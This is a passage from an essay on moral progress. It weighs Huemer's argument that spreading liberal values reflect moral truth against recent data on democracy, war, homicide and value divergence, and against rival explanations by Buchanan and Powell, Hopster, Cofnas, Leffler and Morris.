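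However, the five steps work equally well without moral truth. If people's beliefs tend to become more liberal over time, for whatever reason, and slavery is extremely illiberal, then people would probably come to condemn slavery and abolish it. To justify preferring his version, Huemer has to show that beliefs become more liberal because they become more accurate. The five steps can't show this, so he needs the historical trend to be as broad and steady as he says and rival explanations of it to fail.

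### Where the trends stand now

Huemer's figures on democracy ended in 2010, when democracy appeared to him "poised to take over the globe". Events since then count against that prediction. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) scores countries from 0 to 1 on a liberal democracy index, which covers elections, civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. The scores come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts.

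| Weighting of countries | Peak score | Fall from the peak by 2025 | How far back the 2025 level takes us |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | more than 36% | lowest in over 50 years |

At the end of 2025 there were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, although the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95 depending on how borderline cases are classified. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. About 74 percent of people lived in autocracies, but that share depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy and which has more than a sixth of the world's population.

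Experts may also have become gloomier. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at measures that don't depend on experts' opinions, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. But their data end before the most recent declines, including the United States dropping out of V-Dem's class of liberal democracies in 2025.

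Huemer's best reply is that his trend is measured in centuries. There were only 36 democracies in 1975, and democracy has recovered from worse declines than this one. By the political scientist Samuel Huntington's count, the number of democracies fell from 29 in 1922 to 12 in 1942, then rose past its earlier peak. The present decline still matters for Huemer's mechanism, which requires that reformers be able to speak. Nord and colleagues find that freedom of expression has suffered more than any other aspect of democracy. Between 2015 and 2025 it got substantially worse in 44 countries and better in 11.

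War has also increased. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), there were 65 armed conflicts involving states in 2025, eight of them between states. Both numbers are the highest since its records began in 1946. Organized violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine and some 76,500 civilians and others in one-sided attacks. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026), which uses data from the same program, puts the total at more than 255,000.

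People today are still much less likely to die violently than people in small-scale societies were. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so organized violence accounted for roughly 0.4 percent of deaths in 2025. Including all murders raises the share to about 1 percent, compared with the 10 to 30 percent that Huemer reports for small-scale societies. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that those estimates may be several times too high because they rely on unusually violent sites, but even then today's share would be much lower.

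It is much less certain that the world has become more peaceful since 1945. Very large wars are rare, so a few quiet decades can easily be luck. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, calculated in 2018 that the relative peace between states would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could distinguish it from an ordinary lull.

Murder has followed Huemer's trend more closely. In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, there were more than 10 murders a year per 100,000 people across Western Europe, and as many as 70 in Italy. The rate is now about 1, according to Human Progress' *Homicide rates have declined dramatically over the centuries*. Worldwide, the rate stayed near 6 in the decade before 2015. The United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions* reports that it then fell from 5.9 in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024.

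The medieval homicide figures are rough. The usual graph, from Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term*, combines historians' estimates for whole periods, sometimes a century long, with data from modern death certificates. Historians use killings to measure violence because courts recorded them more consistently than other assaults, but *Hard numbers* re-examines the sources and questions whether they show a steady decline. Medieval population sizes are often guesses. Modern surgeons also save many stabbing victims who would once have died, so the fall in homicide rates overstates the fall in violence.

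Even with better estimates, we would not know why murder became rarer. Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* describes an influential 1981 essay in which Ted Robert Gurr attributed the English decline partly to a growing sensitivity to violence. That explanation would support Huemer's view. But Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where most people live under autocratic governments, had the lowest regional murder rate in the world in 2024, at 0.9 per 100,000. Efficient police can keep murder rare in a country with little respect for individual rights.

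The other trends are mixed. No country still lets one person legally own another, but the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labor in 2021. More than two-thirds of countries have given up the death penalty in law or practice. Women can vote almost everywhere that holds national elections, though Afghanistan under the Taliban holds none and bars girls from secondary school. Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine in a war of conquest that most governments condemned. V-Dem's experts report that torture became substantially worse in 33 countries between 2015 and 2025.

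### Are values converging?

Huemer compares ethics with astronomy. Astronomers in Japan, Egypt and France now agree about the age of the Earth, although their ancestors told very different stories about its origin. He argues that if people can also recognize moral truths, their moral views should gradually converge. Hanson objects that history shows "change, not convergence". Values could shift everywhere while societies remained as far apart as before.

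The World Values Survey, which has surveyed representative samples of adults in seven rounds since 1981, allows a direct test. Researchers analyzed the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round, using answers from about 406,000 respondents in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. A growing spread would mean that countries were diverging.

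By 2022 countries had diverged on 27 of the 40 questions, most sharply on tolerance and obedience. The spread in views grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 percent on euthanasia, and 42 percent on the importance of obedience in children. To check whether the result came from adding more varied countries to the survey, the researchers followed the same 33 countries from the 1990s to the 2010s. They still found divergence, though it had leveled off by the 2000s.

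Divergence between countries is a problem for Huemer if they move in opposite directions, but not if they all become more liberal at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half because Canada changed faster. Meanwhile, the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in a child rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan and fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia. Across Asia and Africa as a whole, answers to the questions on which countries diverged most changed little in either direction.

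Huemer could reply that the spread of a true belief also begins with divergence. If all countries start out rejecting an idea and adopt it one by one, disagreement grows until half have adopted it and then shrinks. Countries disagreed more about evolution in 1900 than in 1800. On this view, the survey data come from partway through the spread of tolerance. That may be right, but then forty years of divergence and forty years of convergence would both fit his theory. To test it, he would need to say roughly when disagreement should start to shrink.

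The survey also leaves out slavery, torture and wars of conquest, on which at least governments' stated positions have converged. But Huemer can't dismiss the survey's questions as irrelevant, because he uses growing tolerance of adultery and homosexuality as examples of reform.

### The hindsight problem

If values had drifted at random for a thousand years, a historian at the end who judged every earlier age by her own values would still find that people had been getting closer to them. In a random walk, the typical distance from the endpoint is proportional to the square root of the number of steps left, so it is about ten steps when 100 remain and about five when 25 remain.

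The hindsight problem therefore challenges Huemer's argument in two ways. The trend may be an illusion, and even if it is real, we may call it an improvement only because it led to our own values.

Huemer has a good answer to the first challenge. Some of his trends can be described without comparing anyone to ourselves, for instance by counting the countries where slavery is legal. A random walk would go in the same direction for twenty decades only about once in 500,000 tries. Even someone who looked through thousands of issues for a trend would be unlikely to find one that steady by luck. The number of slaveholding countries did not fall quite so smoothly, since Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies. But chance alone is still a poor explanation of its fall to zero.

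Hanson thinks this steadiness counts against Huemer. A rational person who expects to be more opposed to slavery next year already has a reason to be more opposed to it now. Her opinions should therefore change only when she learns something she didn't expect, and she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. Hanson concludes that if values have moved the same way for centuries, people were not learning rationally.

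The conclusion is too strong for a single issue. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a practice is wrong. She is about to hear a debate that has a 60 percent chance of going against the practice if it is wrong and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. Afterward she should be 60 percent confident that the practice is wrong if the debate went against it, and 40 percent confident if it didn't. Before the debate, she should expect her later confidence to average 50 percent. But if the practice is in fact wrong, the average is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52 percent. With enough debates, people who reason perfectly will drift toward the truth, though they can't know in advance which direction that is.

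Hanson's point is stronger when applied to many issues at once. Perfect reasoners would find that they had been too harsh about some practices and too lenient about others, so no single outlook would keep gaining support. Nearly uniform movement toward liberal values means that people started with a bias against them. But Huemer himself says that our ancestors were badly biased toward their own group and that reformers slowly corrected this bias.

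The second challenge is harder for Huemer. As he describes it, the debunker would say that people who trust their culture's values because those values strike them as correct are relying on judgments their culture gave them. Like Singer and de Lazari-Radek, he answers that selection and tradition should make people favor their own group, a favoritism that liberal values oppose. So we have some reason to trust liberal values apart from the fact that we hold them.

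Liberal values reject loyalty to the tribe, which counts in their favor, but many other creeds reject it too. Christianity, Islam and communism have all welcomed converts of every nation, and their followers have often punished people who refused to join. Someone who thinks saving souls matters more than individual freedom can also explain away liberalism as the natural bias of people who want to be left alone.

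Huemer's other answer is an analogy with science. He believes that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because his society's experts say so, though he couldn't explain how they worked it out. If he had lived in the Middle Ages, trusting experts in the same way would have given him false beliefs. He still knows the Earth's age, because his society reached its belief by a reliable method. He argues that we can likewise know that slavery is wrong by trusting a culture that reached this view reliably, even though most cultures in history would have misled us.

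The analogy with science shows that a belief learned from one's culture can still be knowledge. But we can tell that science is reliable without first accepting its results. Engineers use it to build things that work, and astronomers use it to predict eclipses to the second, which someone who doubts modern physics can check with a watch. Huemer's main evidence that moral reform is reliable is that it led to the abolition of slavery, torture and conquest, which is evidence of reliability only to people who already think those practices are wrong.

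### Issues that moved the other way

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that moral concern has shrunk as well as grown, and that we overlook the losses because we no longer believe those excluded matter. Ancient Greeks treated the wishes of gods as urgent public business. Many peoples fed their dead and protected their graves, whereas Europeans later burned Egyptian mummies as fuel and ground them up for paint. Infanticide and abortion have gone back and forth between being banned and being normal or even compulsory.

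Some of these changes are changes in factual belief more than in values. Branwen quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote that the reason we don't execute witches is that we don't believe they exist. Similarly, people who stop feeding the dead may care about their ancestors as much as anyone did, but no longer believe the dead need food. The same reasoning weakens one of Huemer's examples of moral progress, the end of witch trials. If people gave up the trials because they stopped believing in magic, the advance was scientific, and the moral views behind the trials may not have changed.

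Huemer can also point out that he only said many moral changes fit a liberal outlook, not that all of them do. He said this pattern needs explaining even if people have changed their minds about graves for unrelated reasons. To damage his argument, a critic needs cases where people became more willing to coerce, degrade or kill one another.

Many practices did not decline steadily, including several on Huemer's own list. *The Narrowing Circle* notes that judicial torture rose and fell repeatedly. Some northern European peoples used little of it before Roman rule and again after Rome fell, but it returned when later states revived Roman law. Europe's worst witch hunts came around 1600, well after the Middle Ages. Conquest also increased before it declined. Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and about 84 percent in 1914, while liberal ideas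 were spreading in Europe. Huemer's trends look smoother than they were because he tends to start tracing a practice when it was at its height.

This is a serious problem for his claim that the trend has lasted for millennia. It is less of a problem for a more modest claim about the last two or three centuries, when people gave up legal slavery, formal empire and torture in open court almost everywhere. But a trend that began in the eighteenth century has many more possible causes, because so much else began around then.

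American prisons are a recent counterexample. State and federal prisons held about 95 of every 100,000 Americans in the early 1970s and about 500 in 2008, and the rate is still several times its early 1970s level. Branwen cites the Justice Department's estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in American detention in 2008, and asks whether long imprisonment in such conditions is kinder than a fixed number of lashes. Public support for the death penalty for murder also rose in Gallup's polls, from 42 percent in 1966 to 80 percent in 1994.

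Huemer could say that this was one country reacting to a wave of crime, and that support for the death penalty has since fallen to not much more than half. A tendency can have exceptions, but he doesn't say how many would refute this one, and without some limit he could describe any setback as temporary.

Factory farming is a worse case, at least for anyone who thinks animals matter, as Huemer does. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most are chickens, and most chickens live crowded into sheds. If these animals' suffering matters even a small fraction as much as ours, it could outweigh much of the progress on Huemer's list.

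Huemer's best reply is that attitudes toward animals didn't get worse. Britain passed its first law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and most rich countries have tightened their laws since. Farmers adopted new methods because they were cheap, and shoppers rarely see the results. On this view, people were already indifferent to animals, and technology increased the harm that their indifference caused. But Huemer uses falling death rates from war and murder as evidence of better values, so to be consistent he must also count the growing harm to animals as evidence of worse ones.

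Huemer's theory that reformers succeed because they are right predicts that people will gradually turn against factory farming, even while it keeps meat cheap. In 2022, about 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming.

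## Explaining the same trend without moral truth

Huemer challenged antirealists to explain how people became more liberal about slavery, women, war and torture at about the same time without discovering any moral truth. Several philosophers have offered explanations, each of which accounts for some parts of the trend better than others. Some leave more room for moral truth than they first appear to.

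### Concern that widens when people feel safe

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell published their explanation in 2016, the same year as Huemer's article, and expanded it in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think moral concern works like a plastic trait in biology, which develops differently in different conditions. Water fleas, for example, grow protective spines or helmets if they detect chemicals that predators release. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) summarizes their view that strangers could bring our ancestors disease, violence, competition for food and disruptive customs, but also trade and mates. Buchanan and Powell therefore think that people surrounded by signs of danger develop a morality that favors their own group, while people in safe and prosperous conditions extend concern to outsiders.

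This explanation accounts for reversals better than Huemer's does. If it is right, people should become less tolerant when they feel threatened, and politicians can exploit this by inventing a threat. The German occupiers of Poland used posters to tell people that Jews carried lice and typhus. British abolitionism also weakened after 1792, when the revolutions in France and Saint-Domingue frightened many of its supporters. But Parliament outlawed the slave trade in 1807, during a long war with Napoleon, so insecurity doesn't always stop moral concern from widening.

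Cofnas objects that Buchanan and Powell's theory can't explain how men treated women. Men never regarded women as outsiders who might infect or attack them. Women had less power, so men could ignore what women wanted. Fear of outsiders also doesn't explain why medieval courts executed their own townspeople for stealing cabbages. The theory explains slavery, racism and conquest fairly well, but these are only part of Huemer's list.

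Even where the theory explains the trend, it doesn't rule out moral truth. Safety may merely make people tolerant, or it may remove fear that had been distorting their judgment. A calm juror usually judges better than a frightened one. Buchanan and Powell believe that moral progress is real, and they think security makes it easier for people to reason about their rules. Anyone who uses their theory to debunk liberal values has to show that feeling safe doesn't make people better at judging right and wrong.

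### Trends that pushed one another along

Jeroen Hopster replied to Huemer in 2019. He accepts that genes can't explain changes as recent as the end of American segregation, but Street never said they could. Hopster concentrates on Huemer's claim that, without moral truth, it would be a coincidence for so many liberal trends to occur together.

A coincidence needs explaining only if the events are independent, and Hopster argues that these moral changes were not. Slavery in the Americas was racist, so opposition to slavery and opposition to racism strengthened each other. Colonies that demanded self-rule strengthened the ideal of government by the people. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Governments also copied, pressured and bargained with one another. Forty-eight governments voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 after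 about two years of negotiation, so their agreement was not 48 separate discoveries. None voted against it, though eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, South Africa and Saudi Arabia.

Borrowing can explain why the trends went the same way, but not why they went toward liberal values. Hopster explains that direction by conditions that many countries shared. They grew richer, healthier and better educated, and they all saw in the Second World War where racism and conquest could lead. On slavery, he relies on the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argued in 2010 that people had long known arguments against slavery, but that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labor was a workable alternative. This fits the economic evidence better than Eric Williams's claim that slavery had become unprofitable, because people can come to see a practice as dispensable while it is still profitable.

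Hopster adds that moral norms usually help people cooperate. Industry and global trade brought strangers of different races and religions into regular contact, and people work together more easily if the rules treat them as equals. Countries that faced the same problems could therefore have adopted similar rules without noticing any moral truth.

This depends on whose problems the norms solve. American planters in 1850 had the problem that slaves ran away, and a law that made Northerners help return them was a solution. *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* (Fuerstein 2025) makes a related criticism of the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, arguing that her account of progress can't support judgments about which changes count as progress without privileging liberal values. Hopster is explaining the changes rather than praising them, so he could say that norms solve the problems of whoever has the power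 to set them. But then we should expect equality to spread only where powerful people find it useful.

Some of Hopster's factors may also involve moral truth. He says that historical experience gives people insight into which norms lead to flourishing and which to suffering. If moral facts are facts about people's interests, as Railton holds, then anyone who learned from Nazism what racial hierarchy does to people learned a moral fact. A naturalist realist can therefore accept nearly everything on Hopster's list. The list is a much bigger problem for Huemer, because on his view moral facts have no effects.

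Hopster also thinks antirealists can better explain periods of decline, since realists have to blame bias each time. This is only partly an advantage, because a long list of causes, some favoring liberal values and some not, can fit almost any history after the fact. His most testable prediction is that a society's moral views will change most when previously excluded groups join the discussion. That seems to be true of slavery and women's rights. But a realist would expect it too, because slaves and women knew things about their treatment that other people didn't.

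### Whether consistency can replace truth

Singer's escalator argument depends on the premise that outsiders' interests matter as much as our own, which logic alone doesn't establish. Huemer argues that antirealists can't explain how people come to accept this premise without appealing to an intuition of moral truth.

Hopster answers that people dislike inconsistency, an idea he takes from the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. In one of Kumar's examples, a vegetarian asks a friend who owns a dog and eats meat how factory farming differs from dog fighting, which the owner already condemns. If the owner can't think of a difference that matters, he will probably change his mind about factory farming. Neither the owner nor his friend has to perceive a moral truth. On this view, reformers are people who keep pointing out an inconsistency that others would rather ignore.

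But the dog owner could also become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable. Americans once faced a similar choice, because the Declaration of Independence said that all men are created equal while the country allowed slavery. Abolitionists resolved the conflict by rejecting slavery. Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, resolved it in March 1861 by saying that the founders had been wrong to assume the races were equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea.

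If people were as likely to reason like Stephens as like the abolitionists, the wish to be consistent would produce no trend. Hopster concedes that consistency can lead people to exclude others as well as include them, and says that other influences, such as lessons from history, determine which they do.

Consistency reasoning doesn't require moral truth, insofar as the wish to be consistent is only a fact about human psychology, but people still have to judge which differences matter. When the dog owner decides that it doesn't matter whether an animal is a pig or a dog, he may be seeing a truth, or he may just be upset by the thought of a suffering pig. To explain why so many people resolved their inconsistencies in a liberal direction, an antirealist needs a widespread motive that favors that direction, and Cofnas proposes two.

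### Bullies, armies and the return of equality

According to Cofnas, Hopster thinks the global culture is liberal partly by accident. Cofnas thinks it is not an accident, because most people in every society have reasons to want liberal treatment for themselves.

The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably lived in groups that a single male dominated by force. Weaker men later joined together to overthrow such bullies, perhaps a couple of hundred thousand years ago. The evidence comes mainly from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's work on modern foragers. In every nomadic foraging society on record, men refuse to take direct orders from one another, and hunters have to share the meat of large animals. People within these groups treat one another more or less as equals, although women usually have less influence than men, and the groups are often murderous toward their neighbors.

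About 10,000 years ago, farming began to bring hierarchy back. Large populations need leaders, and a study of six empires found that another level of hierarchy appeared each time the population grew tenfold. Farmers were probably worse off than foragers in many ways, but they could feed armies. They exterminated or absorbed the foragers they met, and larger hierarchical societies then did the same to smaller ones. During this period, selection between societies worked against liberal values.

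Most people still disliked being dominated. They resisted when they could, though a king with an army is much harder to overthrow than one strong man in a band of thirty. When majorities gained power, they often demanded more liberal treatment for themselves. In terms of the Price equation, liberal values spread through conversion after being selected against for thousands of years.

Cofnas then has to explain why people also came to support better treatment for others. One reason is that successful revolts inspire others. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts named Bett heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In 1791 Olympe de Gouges answered the French revolutionaries' declaration of the rights of man with a declaration of the rights of woman. The revolutionaries later executed her, but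 other women took up her demand.

Another reason is that peaceful societies make people gentler. As governments get better at preventing crime, people see less violence and become more sensitive to it. European governments used to burn criminals alive in front of crowds. Later they hanged them in public, then behind prison walls, and many eventually stopped executing them altogether. People with less to fear also find it easier to empathize with others. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to arouse sympathy for slaves, and it became one of the best-selling books of the nineteenth century.

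On this account, much of Huemer's evidence about violence seems irrelevant to values. The American murder rate fell by about half after the early 1990s, although Americans had not become more opposed to murder. War can also continue when both sides want it to end. A Yanomamö warrior in the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of killing, but that their enemies couldn't be trusted. Once a government can punish attackers, villages like his can make peace without any change in what they want.

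Cofnas's account of early foragers is less secure than his account of recent centuries. Modern foragers mostly live on land that farmers didn't want, so they may differ from earlier ones. In 2022 the anthropologists Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued that many ice-age foragers probably lived in larger, more settled and less equal societies. Around 34,000 years ago, people at Sungir in Russia buried two children with about 10,000 ivory beads, which would have taken years to carve. If early foragers were often unequal, liberalism is less of a return to old habits, although people could still have disliked being dominated.

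Self-interest also explains much better why majorities demand rights than why they grant them to small minorities. In 1996 only 27 percent of Americans told Gallup that the law should recognize same-sex marriages, but 71 percent did in 2023. Gay, lesbian and bisexual people make up less than a tenth of American adults, so they couldn't have won by outvoting everyone else. Cofnas has to appeal to empathy to explain cases like this, which is plausible here because many people changed their minds after a friend or relative came out.

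His account implies that people will care less about foreigners, because they have less contact with them. This seems to be right. In a 2017 survey he cites, 57 percent of likely American voters thought the government spent too much on foreign aid, which was less than 1 percent of the federal budget. The government closed its main aid agency in 2025.

### Are self-interest and empathy blind to moral truth?

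People invent and promote moral beliefs that serve their interests, as when kings teach obedience and their subjects teach equality. Cofnas argues that whichever side has more influence will win, so we don't need moral truth to explain the result. He adds that if American colonists had been responding to a truth about equality, they should have seen that it applied to their slaves. Since the colonists apparently wanted freedom mainly for themselves, he sees no reason to explain the slaves' own demands differently.

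Cofnas thinks empathy evolved because it led animals to care for relatives and for companions who might return the favor. If so, we can explain why people pity slaves without supposing that slavery is wrong. Realists can answer that a person who winces at a whipping has correctly noticed that it hurts. She may have inherited this ability because it helped her ancestors look after their children, but she can use it on strangers too, just as she can use her eyes to read. A naturalist realist can say that in noticing the pain she has noticed what makes the whipping wrong. Non-naturalists can't say this so easily, because they think the wrongness is a further fact beyond the pain, and Cofnas has explained her reaction without that fact.

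Cofnas mainly wants to block Huemer's inference, and he says his argument doesn't disprove realism. Suppose someone thinks realism and antirealism are equally likely, and that realism made the spread of liberal values 80 percent likely. If she thinks antirealism made it only 20 percent likely, she should become 80 percent confident of realism. If Cofnas convinces her that antirealism also made it 80 percent likely, she should stay at 50 percent. If he convinces her only that antirealism made it 60 percent likely, she should be about 57 percent confident of realism, so Huemer's argument would still give realism a little support.

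Hassan says in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that the mere possibility of explanations without moral facts is enough to undermine arguments like Huemer's. But going by the numbers, such an explanation also has to be fairly probable. Hassan identifies some causes that were certainly at work. For example, rulers have often made it expensive to hold beliefs they disapproved of, as when Islamic states taxed non-Muslims, and people tend to go along with a majority even about what they see. In a 1936 experiment, people who judged the movement of a spot of light in a dark room gave more similar answers once they had to describe it to a group.

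At the end of his paper, Cofnas makes the bolder claim that if the explanation without moral truth is better, liberal beliefs are "not likely to correspond to objective truth". His argument doesn't support this. If people would have become liberal whether or not liberalism was true, the fact that they did is not evidence for or against its truth.

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, objects to the claim that self-interest doesn't track moral truth. Some philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes hold that moral rules are the rules a rational person would follow to achieve her own ends. If they are right, people who intelligently pursued their interests and arrived at liberal rules were finding the moral truth. But Arvan grants that Cofnas's argument succeeds against non-naturalists like Huemer.

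Philosophers in this tradition disagree about why self-interest should lead to liberal values. David Gauthier argued that people who compete for scarce goods do better by cooperating, and that others will freely cooperate only on fair terms. Arvan emphasizes uncertainty about the future. People who break moral rules often regret it, so he thinks a prudent person will avoid the risk and treat others fairly. Peter Vanderschraaf found that in models where people learn from experience how to divide things, they tend to settle near equal shares. Arvan argues that because these mechanisms differ, historians could test them by looking at how societies became liberal.

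Whether this counts as moral realism depends partly on definition, since most realists mean that moral truths don't depend on what people want, and Arvan's do. A more serious problem is that this kind of morality gives little protection to people who can't cause trouble for their oppressors. Arvan says that oppression is against the oppressors' long-term interests because the oppressed eventually revolt. But a planter who lived off his slaves for forty years and died rich lost nothing when his grandchildren had to fight a war. Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may benefit for their whole lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral rules apply to everyone.

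Luco's naturalist account seems to avoid this problem. On this account, moral facts are facts about which rules impartially promote well-being, so the slaves' well-being counts whether or not they revolt. Arvan objects that the account doesn't explain why anyone ought to promote well-being impartially. If people ought to because it serves their own ends, Luco's view becomes a version of Arvan's. If they just ought to, Luco has added the kind of non-natural fact that Cofnas's argument makes unnecessary. The same question applies to Railton's view.

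### Beliefs that could have turned out differently

Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, extends Street's dilemma from evolution to culture. He calls an influence contingent if it can shape our moral views without reliably connecting them to moral truth. Conformity, prejudice and propaganda are contingent, and so is much ordinary teaching, since people can teach falsehoods as easily as truths. Leffler argues that such influences explain our present values better than evolution does, because values have changed so much in a few generations.

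As in Street's dilemma, if these influences have no relation to the moral facts, we would know the moral truth only by luck. If there is a relation, non-naturalists have to explain it. Huemer's explanation is that a few reformers intuit moral facts, which themselves have no effects. Leffler thinks this is a poor explanation by scientific standards, because it doesn't predict when or where anyone will have such an intuition, or give us a way to tell a real one from a mistake. By contrast, we can test the claim that trade makes nations more peaceful by improving their opinions of each other.

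This version avoids Enoch's reply to Street, which is that survival is usually good and selection led us to value it. All humans share one evolutionary history, so a single fact about survival might connect our evolved values with the truth. But cultures have made nearly every imaginable moral view popular somewhere, and it is hard to think of a single fact that would connect all those views with the truth.

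Leffler also reaches a different conclusion from Cofnas. He assumes that moral progress is real and that we know some moral truths, and he argues that non-naturalists can't explain this. He thinks naturalist realists can, and so can philosophers who hold that moral truths depend in some way on human attitudes or reason.

Leffler's argument depends heavily on his criticism of Huemer's explanation. If moral debate filters out errors as science does, as Huemer believes, people can learn moral truths from a culture that could have taught them falsehoods. Leffler therefore has to show that moral debate filters out errors less well than Huemer believes, but his comparison of theories does this only indirectly.

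A belief can also depend on an accident and still be justified. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 because mold happened to contaminate one of his dishes, but doctors later tested the drug on patients. If Christopher Leslie Brown is right that Britain's antislavery campaign depended on the American Revolution, many people owe their opposition to slavery to a war that could have gone differently. This is a problem only if they could not check afterward whether slavery was wrong without relying on opinions the campaign gave them.

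In 2024, Blunden and Lane argued that Kitcher's and Anderson's theories of moral progress can't justify our judgments about progress without circularity, because they assume moral universalism, roughly the view that everyone counts, which became widely accepted only recently. Blunden and Lane try to repair this with a pragmatic genealogy, which explains an idea by the practical needs it serves. *Moral Progress and Grand Narrative Genealogy* (2024) criticizes large historical explanations on both sides, including those of Huemer, Railton and the philosopher Nicholas Smyth. It finds that Huemer's doesn't stand up to the historical evidence, that Railton's is too vague about what it connects, and that Smyth's doesn't make clear whether we should trust our judgments of progress.

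### Animals as a test

Hassan argues that a realist who appeals to convergence needs historical evidence that moral argument caused the convergence and that people were persuaded for good reasons. Such evidence is easiest to find where other causes are weak. Animals can't revolt, vote, sue or publicly shame anyone, and most people who help them gain nothing by it. Cofnas accepts, as do Buchanan and Powell, that concern for animals has grown in many countries anyway, so Railton's mechanism of protest can't explain all moral change.

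The explanations make different predictions about which animals people will protect.

| Main cause of concern | Animals that should benefit most | What should happen when protection is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Human self-interest | Those whose good treatment pays | People stop protecting them |
| Safety and prosperity | Harmless animals in rich, peaceful countries | Protection weakens when people feel poor or threatened |
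| Empathy | Those people often see or find appealing | People protect pets but neglect animals out of sight |
| Consistency or moral truth | Those that clearly suffer, however unappealing | Many people accept the cost |

Self-interest does badly on this test. In 2018 about 63 percent of California's voters supported a law that requires more space for hens, pigs and calves, although it was likely to make eggs and pork more expensive. But one vote hardly affects the price of eggs, so a person gives up very little by voting for animals. Most of the eggs Americans bought that year still came from caged hens. Only about 4 percent of Americans told Gallup in 2023 that they were vegetarians, down from 6 percent in 1999.

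Empathy explains the pattern much better. Many people who would be horrified to eat a dog eat pigs, which are probably about as intelligent. The US federal humane slaughter law covers cattle and pigs but not chickens, which make up more than nine in ten of the land animals Americans kill for food. If people were mainly following the evidence about suffering, chickens should have been among the first animals protected.

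A few cases fit reasoning better than empathy. Hardly anyone finds crabs lovable, but in 2022 the British Parliament included them, along with octopuses and lobsters, in a law on animal sentience after a review of about 300 studies found evidence that these animals can feel. However, the law only requires the government to consider their welfare and doesn't ban boiling them alive.

Even from a complete ban, we couldn't tell whether consistency or moral truth was responsible. People who already object to animal suffering, and then learn that lobsters suffer, can come to object to that too without seeing any new moral truth. To separate the two explanations, we would need groups that started with very different values and independently reasoned their way to the same ones, since consistency alone should only make each group's original values more coherent.

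Indian and British reformers may have come independently to the view that animals should be protected. In the third century BC, the emperor Ashoka issued an edict that protected a long list of animals, including bats, turtles and queen ants, about two thousand years before Britain passed its law on cruelty to cattle. The two groups had very different religions and neither needed the other's arguments, so this is the kind of agreement a moral realist would hope for. But Ashoka's contemporaries often had reasons that most modern reformers reject, such as beliefs about rebirth, and both groups could feel pity, which might explain the agreement without moral truth.

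Factory farming could still provide a better test. Huemer's theory predicts that people will turn against it while it still keeps meat cheap. If they do, the change will be hard to explain by self-interest or ordinary empathy. If cheap substitutes for meat arrive first, as wage labor did in Pleasants's account of slavery, people may condemn factory farming only once they no longer need it.

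## Values selected by ways of life, by arguments and by rival cultures

Hopster and Cofnas attribute the spread of liberal values to many causes. Four other accounts each rely mainly on one kind of selection. The archaeologist Ian Morris thinks values survive if they suit a society's way of capturing energy. Pontus Strimling, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, thinks opinions spread if most people accept the kinds of arguments that support them. Sauer thinks institutions preserve improvements. Robin Hanson thinks selection has become too weak to keep our values compatible with our survival.

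### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

In 1982 Morris was on a dig in northern Greece when an old man rode by on a donkey, with his wife walking beside him under a heavy sack. Someone asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris tells this story in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), where he argues that the man was no worse than anyone else and held a farmer's values, which had worked for thousands of years.

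A person needs about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. Morris also counts fuel, animal feed and the energy that goes into tools, clothes and buildings. His figures for early societies are rough estimates.

| Way of life | Energy per person per day | Hierarchy | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 5,000 kcal | People resent anyone who gives orders or hoards, though men have more say than women | People settle many quarrels by force |
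| Farming | roughly 10,000 to 30,000 kcal | People accept kings, lords and husbands as natural superiors | Rulers suppress private violence but use force on inferiors |
| Fossil fuels | up to about 230,000 kcal | People reject political and sexual hierarchy but tolerate some inequality of wealth | Almost any violence seems wrong |

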